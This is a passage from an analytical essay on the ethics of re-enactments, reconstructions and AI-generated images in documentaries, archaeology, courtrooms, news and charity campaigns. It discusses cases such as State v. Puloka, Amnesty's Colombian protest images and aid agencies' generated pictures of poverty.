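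Ofcom's approach has the advantage that a producer can't satisfy it just by adding a caption. A clearly labelled reconstruction that put an innocent man at the scene of a crime could still materially mislead people. The BBC's guidelines give producers more practical help, though some of the cues depend on conventions that viewers have to learn. Directors also slow down genuine footage, so slow motion alone is a weak sign that a scene is acted.

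Carlton Television's *The Connection* (1996) claimed to follow a heroin courier from Colombia to London. The Guardian exposed the film as fake in 1998, and the Independent Television Commission, a British regulator that predated Ofcom, fined Carlton £2 million. Carlton had presented staged scenes as the work of a crew with access to a drug cartel, which gave viewers reason to give the pictures far more weight than a drama. It could have used actors to illustrate a well-documented smuggling route and told viewers it was doing so.

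### Generated re-enactments

A director who generates a re-enactment can be as honest as one who hires actors. On Carroll's and Plantinga's accounts, it makes no difference in principle whether an actor plays the figure holding the briefcase or an AI model generates it. In practice, though, generated scenes are easier to mistake for records of the event.

An actor rarely looks exactly like the person he plays, so people who knew Bloch could have seen that the man on ABC was somebody else. An AI model given reference photographs can put Bloch's own face on the figure, which removes a clue that acted scenes usually provide automatically.

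Acted scenes can also serve as experiments. Suppose a witness says she recognised the driver of a parked car as she drove past at night. A film crew can park a similar car on a dark road, drive past it and see how much of the driver's face is visible. The result depends on real headlights and distances, though it won't settle whether she is telling the truth. In an AI-generated version, the prompt and training data determine how visible the face is, so the scene is no evidence of what she could have seen.

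The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of people who find and license historical material for documentaries, published guidance on generative AI in 2024. The Alliance encourages film-makers to keep using primary sources where they exist, and to research generated scenes as carefully as acted ones. It says film-makers should record what they generated and with which tools, so that colleagues, broadcasters and lawyers don't mistake it for archive material. They should also tell the audience, for example with on-screen text, a distinctive visual style or a note in the credits. The Alliance also asks film-makers to take special care when simulating real people.

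Archive producers have good reason to want the internal records because they often license footage from older films. If one documentary contains a convincing AI-generated scene of a street in 1910, a researcher may find it twenty years later and put it in another documentary as genuine. Neither film-maker would have lied, and a good record could have prevented the mistake.

Netflix's *What Jennifer Did* (2024) prompted the best-known dispute of this kind, although it concerned still photographs, not a re-enactment. The film is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian accused of arranging an attack on her parents in which her mother died. The website Futurism pointed out that some photographs of a smiling Pan had misshapen hands and other distortions typical of image models. The film showed these photographs while a former schoolfriend described her as happy and confident. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive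 producer, told the Toronto Star that the photographs were real and that the film-makers had changed the background to protect the person who supplied them.

Grimaldi's explanation may be true, but it does not easily account for the distorted hands, which are in the foreground. An AI tool for enlarging or sharpening old snapshots could have distorted them without anyone asking for a new picture of Pan. The distortions therefore suggest, but do not establish, that a model generated her. It is easier to judge what the film-makers told viewers. They presented the photographs as snapshots from Pan's life to support a claim about her character, and gave no sign that anyone had altered them. Even if Grimaldi is right, viewers needed to know that only part of each picture was a photographic trace.

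A documentary can disguise its sources and still disclose the alteration. David France's *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows gay and lesbian Chechens fleeing persecution. France used AI to replace their faces with those of volunteers, told viewers at the start that he had disguised people, and left a slight blur around the altered faces. The expressions and movements still came from the people he filmed, so viewers could rely on those, though not on the facial features.

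### When a clip loses its label

A label at the start of a film informs only people who see the start. In November 1920, three years after the revolution, the director Nikolai Evreinov staged the storming of the Winter Palace in Petrograd with thousands of performers before a huge crowd. Nobody in the square could have mistaken it for the original event. But someone later retouched a photograph of the performance to remove the spectators and the director's platform, and publishers printed it as a picture of 1917.

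Social media makes this much easier, because anyone can cut ten seconds from a documentary and post them. A person who knowingly presents a re-enactment as real footage is responsible for the deception. That doesn't mean the film-maker can ignore the risk, particularly with a generated scene that looks like a phone video and shows a real person's face.

Parts of the SPJ's 2014 code also apply to re-enactments without mentioning them. SPJ asked journalists to take special care not to misrepresent a story when promoting or previewing it, which covers a trailer made from the most dramatic acted shots. It also asked them to consider the "extended reach and permanence of publication". The society's online discussion of the code includes advice to make explanations easy to find wherever a newsroom shares the pictures.

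A single notice before the film is therefore not enough for a generated re-enactment that could pass for a record. A caption shown throughout the scene will appear in most clips, though someone could deliberately crop it out. A visible style is harder to remove. France's blur remains in any short extract, and a re-enactment drawn in charcoal would still look like a drawing without a caption. With such a style, though, viewers may learn less about how an event looked, which was sometimes the reason for re-enacting it.

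The word "re-enactment" also doesn't tell viewers whose account they are watching, which they may need to know. If someone posts a single version of the shooting from *The Thin Blue Line* with only that word as a caption, viewers will know that they are watching actors, but many will assume that the actors are performing what Morris believes happened. A better caption would name the witness whose account it is and add that other witnesses disagreed.

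## Reconstructions that fill in what no camera recorded

A caption on a re-enactment can name the witness whose account the actors perform, but many events have no such witness. Nobody alive has seen a Roman town in use, and sometimes nobody saw two cars collide. Anyone who reconstructs such a scene has to deal with gaps in the evidence.

A writer can leave some gaps in the evidence unfilled, but an artist who draws a house's upper floor has to show either windows or a blank wall. In a photorealistic picture, the invented windows look as sharp as the excavated doorstep below them, so a viewer who knows that the picture is a reconstruction may still be unable to tell which parts to believe.

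### Archaeology's answer

Archaeologists who build computer models of ruins have worked on this problem for about twenty years. Their main agreed rules are in the London Charter (version 2.1, February 2009), which sets out principles for computer-made pictures of cultural heritage. The charter grew out of a King's College London project on how to document the thinking behind a 3D model. Archaeologists call this record of the modeller's decisions "paradata", to distinguish it from the data that describe the model's shape.

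*Principle 4* of the London Charter says that makers should tell users whether a picture aims to show the present state of a site, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. They should publish their sources and explain how they got from those sources to the picture, including their creative decisions. They should also identify guesses that depend on other guesses.

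The Seville Principles, published as *International Principles of Virtual Archaeology* (2011), adapt these ideas to archaeology. *The principles of the Seville Charter* (López Menchero and Grande, 2018) gives their definitions, which distinguish several things people loosely call reconstruction. Virtual anastylosis puts surviving pieces back together, such as the fallen drums of a column. Virtual reconstruction recovers a building or object from its physical remains, reasonable comparisons and other scholarly work. Virtual recreation covers a whole site at a particular moment, with its surroundings and customs. By these definitions, Google's suggested view of Pompeii would be a recreation, which is the most ambitious of these and usually involves the most guesswork.

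Suppose archaeologists have excavated a short stretch of street in a Roman town, and a museum wants a photorealistic picture of it on a busy morning. The picture's paradata might begin like this.

| What the picture shows | What the excavators found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stone paving with wheel ruts | The paving, in place, with ruts | Evidenced |
| A shop with a stone counter | Waist-high walls and most of the counter | Evidenced to waist height, inferred above |
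| An upper floor | The base of a staircase; similar houses elsewhere had upper floors | Inferred |
| A balcony over the pavement | Nothing here; some similar houses had one | Inferred, and only if there was an upper floor |
| Red walls along the whole street | Flakes of red plaster below one wall | Evidenced for one wall, guessed for the others |
| Loaves on the counter | An oven two doors away | Guessed |
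| A woman buying bread, a dog, a striped awning | Nothing | Invented |

The balcony shows why the Charter's rule about dependent guesses is useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the archaeologists are 80 per cent sure the staircase led to an upper floor. If it did, they think there is a 50 per cent chance of a balcony, and if there was a balcony, a 60 per cent chance that it had a solid front instead of a railing. The chance that the street had the solid-fronted balcony in the picture is then

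0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24,

or about one in four. Each guess was reasonable, but the finished balcony is probably wrong. It also casts a shadow, so a visitor who concludes that Roman shoppers bought their bread in the gloom is relying on all of these guesses without knowing it.

An archaeologist who models the balcony by hand has to decide how deep to make it, and she can write down why. If she asks an image model for the same street, the depth comes from patterns in the training pictures, which may include film sets and other people's reconstructions. She can record her prompt, the name of the model and the reference pictures she supplied, but not a reason for the depth of the balcony or the stripes on the awning, because nobody decided on them. To meet the Charter's standard, she would have to look for evidence for each element of the finished picture and remove or list whatever has none.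 That could take longer than generating the picture, and she might easily overlook a detail that looks plausible.

Even without image models, archaeologists follow these rules unevenly. Some publish a second version of a model that uses colours to mark the strength of the evidence, but few virtual reconstructions include such a version. ICOMOS, an international body of heritage professionals, ratified the Seville Principles in 2017. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (2025) argues that their impact depends on how people put them into practice, and proposes an oversight committee and a website. Like the Google Earth watermark, paradata is most useful to people who go looking for it, and a screenshot of the busy street will circulate without its table.

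### Illustrative aids in American courts

Jurors can't browse a website of paradata during a trial, and they may send someone to prison because of what they think a picture shows. American federal courts deal with this by deciding how a picture may be used. Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in December 2024, covers "illustrative aids". The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* defines these as presentations that help jurors understand evidence or argument but are not evidence themselves. Examples include drawings, diagrams, video depictions and computer simulations.

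Suppose an engineer testifies that a car was travelling at 50 miles per hour when it hit a cyclist, and a lawyer plays an animation of the crash while the engineer explains her calculations. The animation can help jurors follow how speed and braking distance are related, but it doesn't add to the proof that the car was travelling at 50. If the lawyer offers a simulation to prove the car's speed, it has to pass the tests for evidence.

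A judge may allow an aid unless certain dangers, such as misleading the jury, substantially outweigh its usefulness. The note singles out the danger that an aid "might appear to be substantive evidence of a disputed event". This danger is real with photorealistic animation, which has to show the driver's face and where he is looking. If the animator shows him glancing at a phone that no witness mentioned, the judge can order a change.

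The rule also bars jurors from taking the aid into the jury room unless all the parties agree or the judge finds good cause. If they do take it, the judge must, on request, tell them that it isn't evidence and cannot prove any fact. The lawyers who drafted the rule worried that jurors would otherwise give too much weight to the witness who had used the aid. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) note in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that the rule was the first codified standard for such aids in federal trials.

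Archaeologists classify each element of a picture separately, whereas courts applying Rule 107 classify the picture as a whole. The court's method is quicker, and a judge who hears from both sides makes the decision. But it relies on jurors to remember the testimony and set aside the picture, which may be more memorable. Jurors also don't learn which parts of a permitted animation came from measurements unless a lawyer brings this up.

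A case in Arizona shows that a clear label may not be enough even for a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey addressed the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure began by saying it was a version of him "recreated through AI" and later told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness". The judge imposed 10.5 years. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable video. The court ordered a new sentencing hearing, according to Bontke's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (2026).

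Nobody in the courtroom could have thought that Pelkey had recorded the message, so nobody was deceived about how his family made it. But the label didn't establish whether Pelkey would have said any of it. If his sister had told the judge that she believed her brother would have forgiven the man who killed him, the judge would have heard this as her opinion. In the video, a likeness of Pelkey expressed the same opinion in the first person and described the video as "a true representation" of who he was.

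### *State v. Puloka*

The best-known ruling on AI enhancement came from a state court, where different rules apply. Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting in Washington state. A bystander had filmed ten seconds of it on a phone. Puloka argued self-defence and, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, claimed the footage would show him trying to calm the situation. The original video was already in evidence, but it was blurred and blocky. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes how a defence expert used a Topaz Labs AI program to raise the resolution and sharpen the edges, then processed the video further with an Adobe program.

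The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the new version had sixteen times as many pixels as the original. He said the program had added information, removed features and altered shapes and colours. The court accepted in its order that the tool had "created false image detail", as quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*.

In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts use a test from *Frye v. United States*, under which a new scientific technique must be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The two sides disagreed about which community that was. Film and television producers routinely use such programs, but the prosecution's expert argued, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who need methods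 that others can reproduce. The judge agreed. The defence expert had admitted that he did not know what videos the developers had trained the model on, or whether it used generative AI.

The judge also thought the video would lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). A witness who has watched an enhanced video of a shooting may struggle to separate it from her own memory.

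A test of general acceptance can be criticised for excluding almost any new technique, however well it works. Here it also kept out evidence that Puloka thought supported his defence. A more direct test would be to blur sharp footage, run it through the program and count how often the result matches the original. Nobody presented such a study to the court. Without one, the jury would have had no way to know whether a raised hand in the enhanced version was in the phone's recording or was added by the program, and the original video was available to them anyway.

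### Proposed Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers offered the video through an expert, whom the prosecution could question. Federal rulemakers have been more worried about parties who present AI output without an expert. Furman's (2026) memo to his superiors, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the problem of a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Federal Rule 702 requires experts to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply to such a witness.

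The committee's proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025 for six months of comment, would apply the same requirements to the output itself. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts needed a rule now, especially in criminal cases. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet. Most agreed that the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. A party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, and the draft note mentions validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. If a defendant's cousin had enhanced the Puloka video at home and simply handed it over in federal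 court, this draft would probably keep it from the jury.

The committee still decided not to advance the draft. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed in June and sent the rule back for study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

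In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution: courts should treat AI statements as hearsay, since a witness generally may not repeat what another person told her either. This suits a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime. It is less clear how it would apply to an enhanced video, where the same frame contains both what the camera recorded and what the model added. Furman's committee doubted that the hearsay rule would help with AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

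A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with pictures that one side calls fake. The accusing party would first have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item "in whole or in part". The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because so few cases have come up. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That count of challenges would miss any fake that nobody in court suspected.

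### Why "enhanced" is the wrong word

"Enhanced" suggests that software brought out detail already in the picture. Some software does this. Brightening a dark photograph reveals differences that the camera recorded but a viewer could not see. Combining several frames of a video can also recover real detail, because each frame captures the scene from a slightly different position.

A single blurred frame, however, may not contain enough information to recover the lost detail. Suppose one pixel of a cheap camera covers an area that a better camera would record as four pixels. If the area is plain grey cloth, the four might each have a brightness of 100. If it contains the edge of a dark object, two might have a brightness of 0 and two of 200. The average is 100 in both cases, so the cheap camera stores the same number. No program can work out from that number alone whether the area was plain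 cloth or contained an edge.

Interpolation, an older way of enlarging pictures, calculates the missing pixels from their neighbours by a fixed formula. A new pixel halfway between pixels with values of 100 and 140 might get 120. The result is larger but still soft, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. An AI upscaler has learned from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures which sharp patterns usually go with which blurs. It draws a likely pattern in place of each blur, so the picture is better described as redrawn than enlarged. On average this may well come closer to the truth than interpolation does, but in any particular picture an edge it draws may be wrong and still look as crisp as a correct one.

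On 7 January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Within hours, people had used AI tools to "unmask" the agent in stills from bystanders' videos, and the resulting faces spread widely. Some users attached a name to one of the faces, and uninvolved men with that name had to deny being the agent.

An unmasking tool has even less information about the face than an upscaler does, because blurred pixels record some light from the face, while the pixels over the agent's mouth recorded only cloth. Two men with similar eyes and very different jaws would have looked much the same in the video, so the tool would have been about as likely to draw a given jaw for one as for the other. By the measure Fallis uses, the lower half of the picture carried almost no information about who the agent was. Anyone could have checked this by running the tool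 several times on the same still and comparing the chins.

On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city. People shared an AI-enhanced still of the moments before his death, made from a blurry frame of a genuine video. One of the agents in it had no head, but the picture was convincing enough for Senator Dick Durbin to display it on the Senate floor.

The killing was real despite the picture's errors, and Durbin did not need false detail to show that it happened. But people disagreed about small details in the footage. Federal officials said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun, whereas bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone. In a blurred frame, a phone and a small gun can both appear as a dark smudge. An upscaler will give the smudge sharp edges, and a viewer who wants to know what was in his hand may take this invented detail as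 the answer. The missing head was a useful warning that the picture was unreliable. A better program would have avoided that error but would still have had to invent detail in the hand.

Police have begun to use image models in a similar way. In 2025 the police department of Goodyear, Arizona, published photorealistic portraits of suspects. Its forensic artist made each one by giving ChatGPT a sketch based on a witness's description. The department argued that people now scroll past pencil drawings but will pay attention to something that looks like a photograph.

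A police sketch shows roughly how little the artist knows. A few lines for the hair indicate that it was short and dark, and nobody expects them to match a real man's fringe. An AI-generated portrait has individual hairs, pores and a particular pair of ears, none of which the witness may have mentioned. Someone who knows the real suspect might rule him out because the ears are wrong, and someone else might report a neighbour whose ears match. More calls to the police would therefore be weak evidence that the portraits work. A better measure would be how often callers named the right person, compared with callers who had seen only the sketch.

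### What reconstructions teach

Reconstructions are well justified where people need to understand how things fitted together. A page of measurements gives most readers little idea of how narrow a street was, or whether a driver could have seen a cyclist behind a parked van, but a picture can show either at a glance. Building a reconstruction also forces experts to notice what they don't know. An archaeologist who has written about a shop for years may never have asked how its roof met the house next door, but she has to decide before she can finish a model of it.

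Beacham (2011), in *Concerning the Paradox of Paradata*, argues that written history has always been a mixture of fact and conjecture, sometimes an unstable one, and that documenting the mixture can make 3D models respectable scholarship too. The comparison is fair to scholars but less so to their audiences, because a historian can write "perhaps" in the middle of a sentence, where every reader will see it, while the equivalent for a picture is usually in a separate document.

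How much invented details matter depends on what viewers will use the picture to decide. A wrong idea about awnings does a museum visitor little harm, and the visitor has probably learned something true about the width of the street. The people who tried to identify the agent in Minneapolis were looking at exactly the details that a program might have invented, and Puloka's jury would have been too. In such cases, a general warning that the picture is a reconstruction helps viewers little, and it is safer to show them the blurry original.

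The maker of a worthwhile reconstruction can show some of the uncertainty in the picture itself. The museum could show the excavated walls in full colour and the upper floor as a pale outline, though the street would look less lifelike. It could also show two versions side by side, one with a balcony and one without, so that visitors could see how much the light in the street depends on a guess. A police artist could publish several portraits that agree only where the witness was sure. That would be more honest than publishing a single face, though each extra portrait might resemble somebody innocent.

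## Illustrations of a type of event rather than a particular one

A generic illustration doesn't have to match any particular scene, unlike a reconstruction, which depicts one even when the artist has to guess much of it. An editor who puts a picture of a flooded street beside an article on flood insurance usually means only that such floods happen, but many readers will conclude that the street and cars in the picture were really flooded.

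A picture of a flooded street can be used to claim "this happened" or "things like this happen." The first claim is false if the street never flooded, but the second is true as long as some streets flood in roughly that way, so a picture of an invented street can illustrate it honestly. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of a picture of an eagle beside a dictionary definition, which stands for eagles in general rather than any one bird.

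A drawing can easily illustrate a type rather than a particular case, because readers have no reason to think that a drawing of a bird, for example, shows one actual bird. But viewers who mistake a photorealistic illustration of a street for a photograph will assume that it shows a particular street, even if the editor never meant to claim this.

A real photograph is also better evidence for the general claim. A real photograph of a flooded street proves that at least one street has flooded, whereas a generated picture doesn't. This difference hardly matters for floods, because everyone knows that streets flood, but it matters a great deal when the subject is police violence and the government denies that there was any.

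### Stock photographs and the German rule

Editors had this problem long before AI image generators. Stock agencies license photographs taken in advance, often with paid models, so the same picture of a worried woman with a pile of bills may illustrate one article about debt and another about divorce. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Risks and opportunities of stock, handout and AI-generated images*, a guide for American newsrooms, treats stock and AI-generated pictures together for this reason. It mainly warns that a generic picture may not match the story, especially one about a local event.

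A recent Austrian case shows how a picture meant to illustrate a general claim can seem to show a particular event. The newspaper Der Grazer reported a study by the city of Graz and the chamber of commerce, which had found few people in the city centre on Saturdays, and illustrated the article with an unlabelled stock photograph. The paper argued that the picture merely illustrated the findings, and that nobody had claimed it was recent, since it obviously showed summer, or that it was taken on a Saturday. The Austrian press council, Österreichischer Presserat (2026), replied that editors must label stock photographs, and thought the omission mattered particularly because the caption mentioned the yawning emptiness on Saturdays. A photograph can show only that a street was empty once, not that it is often empty, and the caption gave readers good reason to think this one was taken on one of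 those Saturdays.

Guideline 2.2 of the German Press Code covers "symbolic photographs". According to the English version, Deutscher Presserat's *German Press Code* (2017), editors must clarify, in the caption or accompanying text, any illustration that a casual reader could take for a documentary picture. The guideline applies to substitutes, such as a picture of a similar subject at a different time, as well as re-enacted scenes, photomontages and "artificially visualised events". The current German version, Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), keeps the same test.

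This test depends on what a hurried reader might think, so it applies even if the editor meant the picture only as an example. It also applies whether the picture came from a camera, a montage or an AI model, so the rule covered photorealistic AI images before anyone could make them.

The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat), run by the publishers' and journalists' associations, applied the rule to AI images in December 2023. It reprimanded the magazine Lisa for publishing unlabelled AI-generated pictures of dishes in a special issue with 99 pasta recipes (*Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden*, 2023). The recipes were also AI-generated, but the council didn't object to them because the code doesn't require labels on AI-written text.

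Generated pictures of pasta can warrant a reprimand because people look at the picture beside a recipe to see how the dish turns out, and they assume that somebody cooked it. A generated picture shows only what dishes with similar descriptions tend to look like, so readers can't tell from it whether the recipe works.

In September 2024 the council stated a broader rule, that editors must label pictures made with AI as symbolic pictures (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). Its spokesman, Manfred Protze, said the pictures must not give the impression that they depict reality. Taken literally, the rule would require a label on a generated cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph. Guideline 2.2 seems the better rule because it would not require a label in that case.

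A label also doesn't make every picture acceptable. In Deutscher Presserat's *Unwohlsein bei der Auswahl eines Fotos* (2019), the council ruled that a newspaper should not have used a symbolic photograph with an article at all, because it represented the events so poorly that it could grossly mislead readers. Leaving off the label was a separate fault, which the newspaper's technical problems did not excuse.

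### Amnesty's pictures of the Colombian protests

In April 2023 the Norwegian branch of Amnesty International posted three AI-generated pictures to mark two years since Colombia's National Strike, a wave of protests in which dozens of people died. One showed police officers dragging away a woman wearing a Colombian flag. Text across another said that police officials had raped and insulted women and LGBTI people at the protests. Each picture had a small note in the corner that read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

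Amnesty used AI-generated images mainly to protect people. It told Gizmodo that many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and that the Colombian authorities were prosecuting some who had not. It added that much of the abuse took place in the dark, after the security forces had cut off the electricity. In a statement in VICE's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), Amnesty called the images a "symbolic example" of the fear that victims still felt. It said it had used vivid colours and left in imperfections so that nobody would mistake the images for photographs.

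The danger to protesters was a serious reason to avoid photographs. Under the German Press Code, editors should also consider whether a photograph could expose opponents of a dangerous government to persecution. The label would probably have satisfied guideline 2.2. There is little sign that the pictures deceived anyone about how Amnesty made them.

The imperfections were a worse idea. The stripes of the flag were in the wrong order, and Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI-generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash* (2023) reported that the police uniforms were out of date. A viewer who doesn't know the Colombian flag gets no warning from such a mistake, and a Colombian who does may reasonably wonder what else Amnesty got wrong. Even a picture of a type of event can be inaccurate about the type, as when it shows Colombian police in outdated uniforms.

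Most of the criticism applied whether or not the pictures deceived anyone. Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights group WITNESS, told Gizmodo that he had spent five years talking to activists and journalists whose real footage people had dismissed as fake. He feared that Amnesty's example would make this worse, particularly for small local groups whose governments repeatedly try to discredit them. The media scholar Roland Meyer thought the pictures could devalue the work of those who had documented the abuses.

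By Fallis's measure, a picture of police violence from a human rights organisation becomes weaker evidence if such organisations also publish invented ones. The label prevents this for people who see and trust it, but a hostile official can quote it as proof that Amnesty makes up its pictures.

Amnesty also had alternatives. VICE pointed out that there were thousands of real photographs of the protests and that Amnesty had worked with photojournalists there. Amnesty had posted the generated pictures alongside an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a Colombian who lost an eye in the protests and later sought asylum in Norway. For people who could not safely appear, Amnesty could have blurred faces or replaced them, as David France did in *Welcome to Chechnya*, and kept the rest of the scene as a trace. That would not have helped with abuses that happened in the dark and were never filmed,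 but a drawing would have protected the victims as well as a generated picture did.

Amnesty removed the pictures within days. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, said the organization did not want criticism of the pictures to distract from support for the victims. In saying this, she did not concede that the pictures were misleading.

### Generated pictures of poverty

A larger dispute followed in October 2025, when The Guardian reported that aid agencies were using AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence. The report drew on the work of Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. He has collected over 100 such pictures, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. Campaigners have long used the phrase "poverty porn" for pictures that exploit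 poor people's suffering to raise money. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) warned of "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a commentary in The Lancet Global Health.

The charities' best defence is again that no real person is exposed. A photograph of a starving child may stay in circulation for the rest of that child's life, and a survivor of rape may find it traumatic to pose for a campaign. Some charities have other motives too. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reprints Alenichev's remark to The Guardian that synthetic images are attractive because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent and everything".

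Using real photographs wouldn't guarantee honesty. *Assembling a global health image*, a study based on photographers' experiences, reports that global health photography increasingly involves staging and re-enacting stereotypical scenes. A charity that has a photographer pose a village child with an empty bowl exposes the child and may still mislead donors.

But a reporter could find the child in a staged photograph and ask whether she was hungry, and she could complain about the picture herself. An invented child can't contradict the charity. This is particularly troubling when a picture stands in for testimony, as in a UN video that contained AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict. Such scenes are fiction unless they follow a survivor's account. PetaPixel says the UN took the video down after The Guardian asked about it.

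Critics also object to the impression the pictures give of poor people in general. Alenichev lists children with empty plates and cracked earth as part of the pictures' "visual grammar". *The elephant in the room*, a paper on AI and global health images, argues that it is hardly surprising when a program trained on millions of stereotyped pictures of Africa produces more of them. In an earlier experiment, Alenichev and other researchers prompted the image model Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering white children, and it kept making the children Black.

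This objection applies even if every viewer knows that the pictures are AI-generated. Someone who sees fifty labelled pictures of Africans on cracked earth won't think the people are real, but may well come away with a false idea of what African countries are like. The claim that "things like this happen" is true of drought, but it is a poor guide to how often drought happens or to whom, and labelling the pictures as AI-generated doesn't correct the false impression.

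In a report published in March 2026, researchers at the University of East Anglia studied 171 AI-generated pictures from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, WWF and the World Health Organization. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 pictures. Nearly 70 per cent of the pictures were meant to look photorealistic, and 85 per cent had captions saying they were AI-generated. The researchers also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the pictures were authentic, 122 were about their technical quality, and only 80 were about the humanitarian issue.

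The comments suggest that the pictures distracted people, but social media commenters may not be typical donors. It would also help to know how many comments on a similar campaign with real photographs are about the cause. The labelling figure may be too high, because researchers can count only the AI pictures they recognise, and a caption makes them easy to recognise. In a survey of 116 people described in the International Broadcasting Trust's *Charities are using AI images. Most of them haven’t told anyone*, more than half of those who used AI imagery did not label it, and 94 per cent were unclear about their disclosure obligations.

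According to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026), the East Anglia report says that donors could give money because of fabricated evidence they believe is documentary. This is the clearest case of a generic illustration that deceives. A donor who sees a labelled picture and gives because children do go hungry has not made a mistake, but one who gives to help the girl in the picture has made one if she does not exist.

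Stock sites make such mistakes more likely. When PetaPixel searched for "poverty" on the stock site Freepik, every picture it found was AI-generated. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told The Guardian that customers around the world create the demand and that trying to stop it was "like trying to dry the ocean". Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, says the pictures for sale are clearly labelled as AI, so buyers are not deceived, but finds the market more alarming for that reason. Buyers may not pass the label on. Kirschner (2023), for instance, reported in *Adobe is selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Hamas war* that some websites had used pictures of the war from Adobe's stock site without marking them as fake.

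Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article from the British network of development organisations, recommends that charities that still want to use AI avoid photorealism. It says that clearly stylised pictures tend to be better received. It also suggests that the people a picture represents help write the prompt and approve the result. That could reduce stereotypes, although their approval would not make a picture of an invented child evidence of real events.

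### What newsrooms allow

Some news organisations' rules on generated illustrations depend on how realistic a picture looks, others on what it is used for, and others on whether it has a label. A magazine picture of a flooded street beside an essay on climate change is a useful test of these rules.

In 2023, the Associated Press (AP) said it would not transmit AI-generated images that it suspected or knew to be "false depictions of reality". It made an exception for a generated picture that was itself the subject of a news story, if the caption clearly labelled it. AP could have distributed the picture of the flooded street, with a label, for a story about how it had fooled a mayor, but not to decorate a story about floods. AP revised its AI guidelines in July 2026. The summary in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) covers tasks such as research, translation and headlines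 but does not mention pictures, so the wording of the 2023 rule may no longer be current.

BBC guidance says staff must not use generative AI for factual research and news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. Staff must also clearly label artificial output that audiences could mistake for real output, according to an unofficial copy of the BBC's advice on transparency. A BBC news report therefore could not use the generated street, but a programme outside news might be able to use it with a label.

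By contrast, *Applying Standards to Generative AI Tools*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, says that PBS's existing editorial standards already address many of the issues. Producers therefore have to judge a generated image of a street much as they would a misleading stock photograph. This avoids a rule that new software will soon make obsolete, but two careful producers could reach different conclusions.

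The World Health Organization has the simplest rule based on realism. *External facing* (Pujari, 2026), an entry in its online AI guidance, allows staff to use AI for non-realistic images in public reports and presentations, but forbids them to use it, even internally, to create or alter realistic images of people, places or situations. The rule would forbid the photorealistic street but allow a watercolour of it.

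As with re-enactments, a visibly artificial style is more likely than a caption to remain when someone screenshots the image, which is a reason to base the rule on realism. But such a rule does not prevent stereotyping, since a watercolour of a starving African child can repeat a stereotype as easily as a photograph can.

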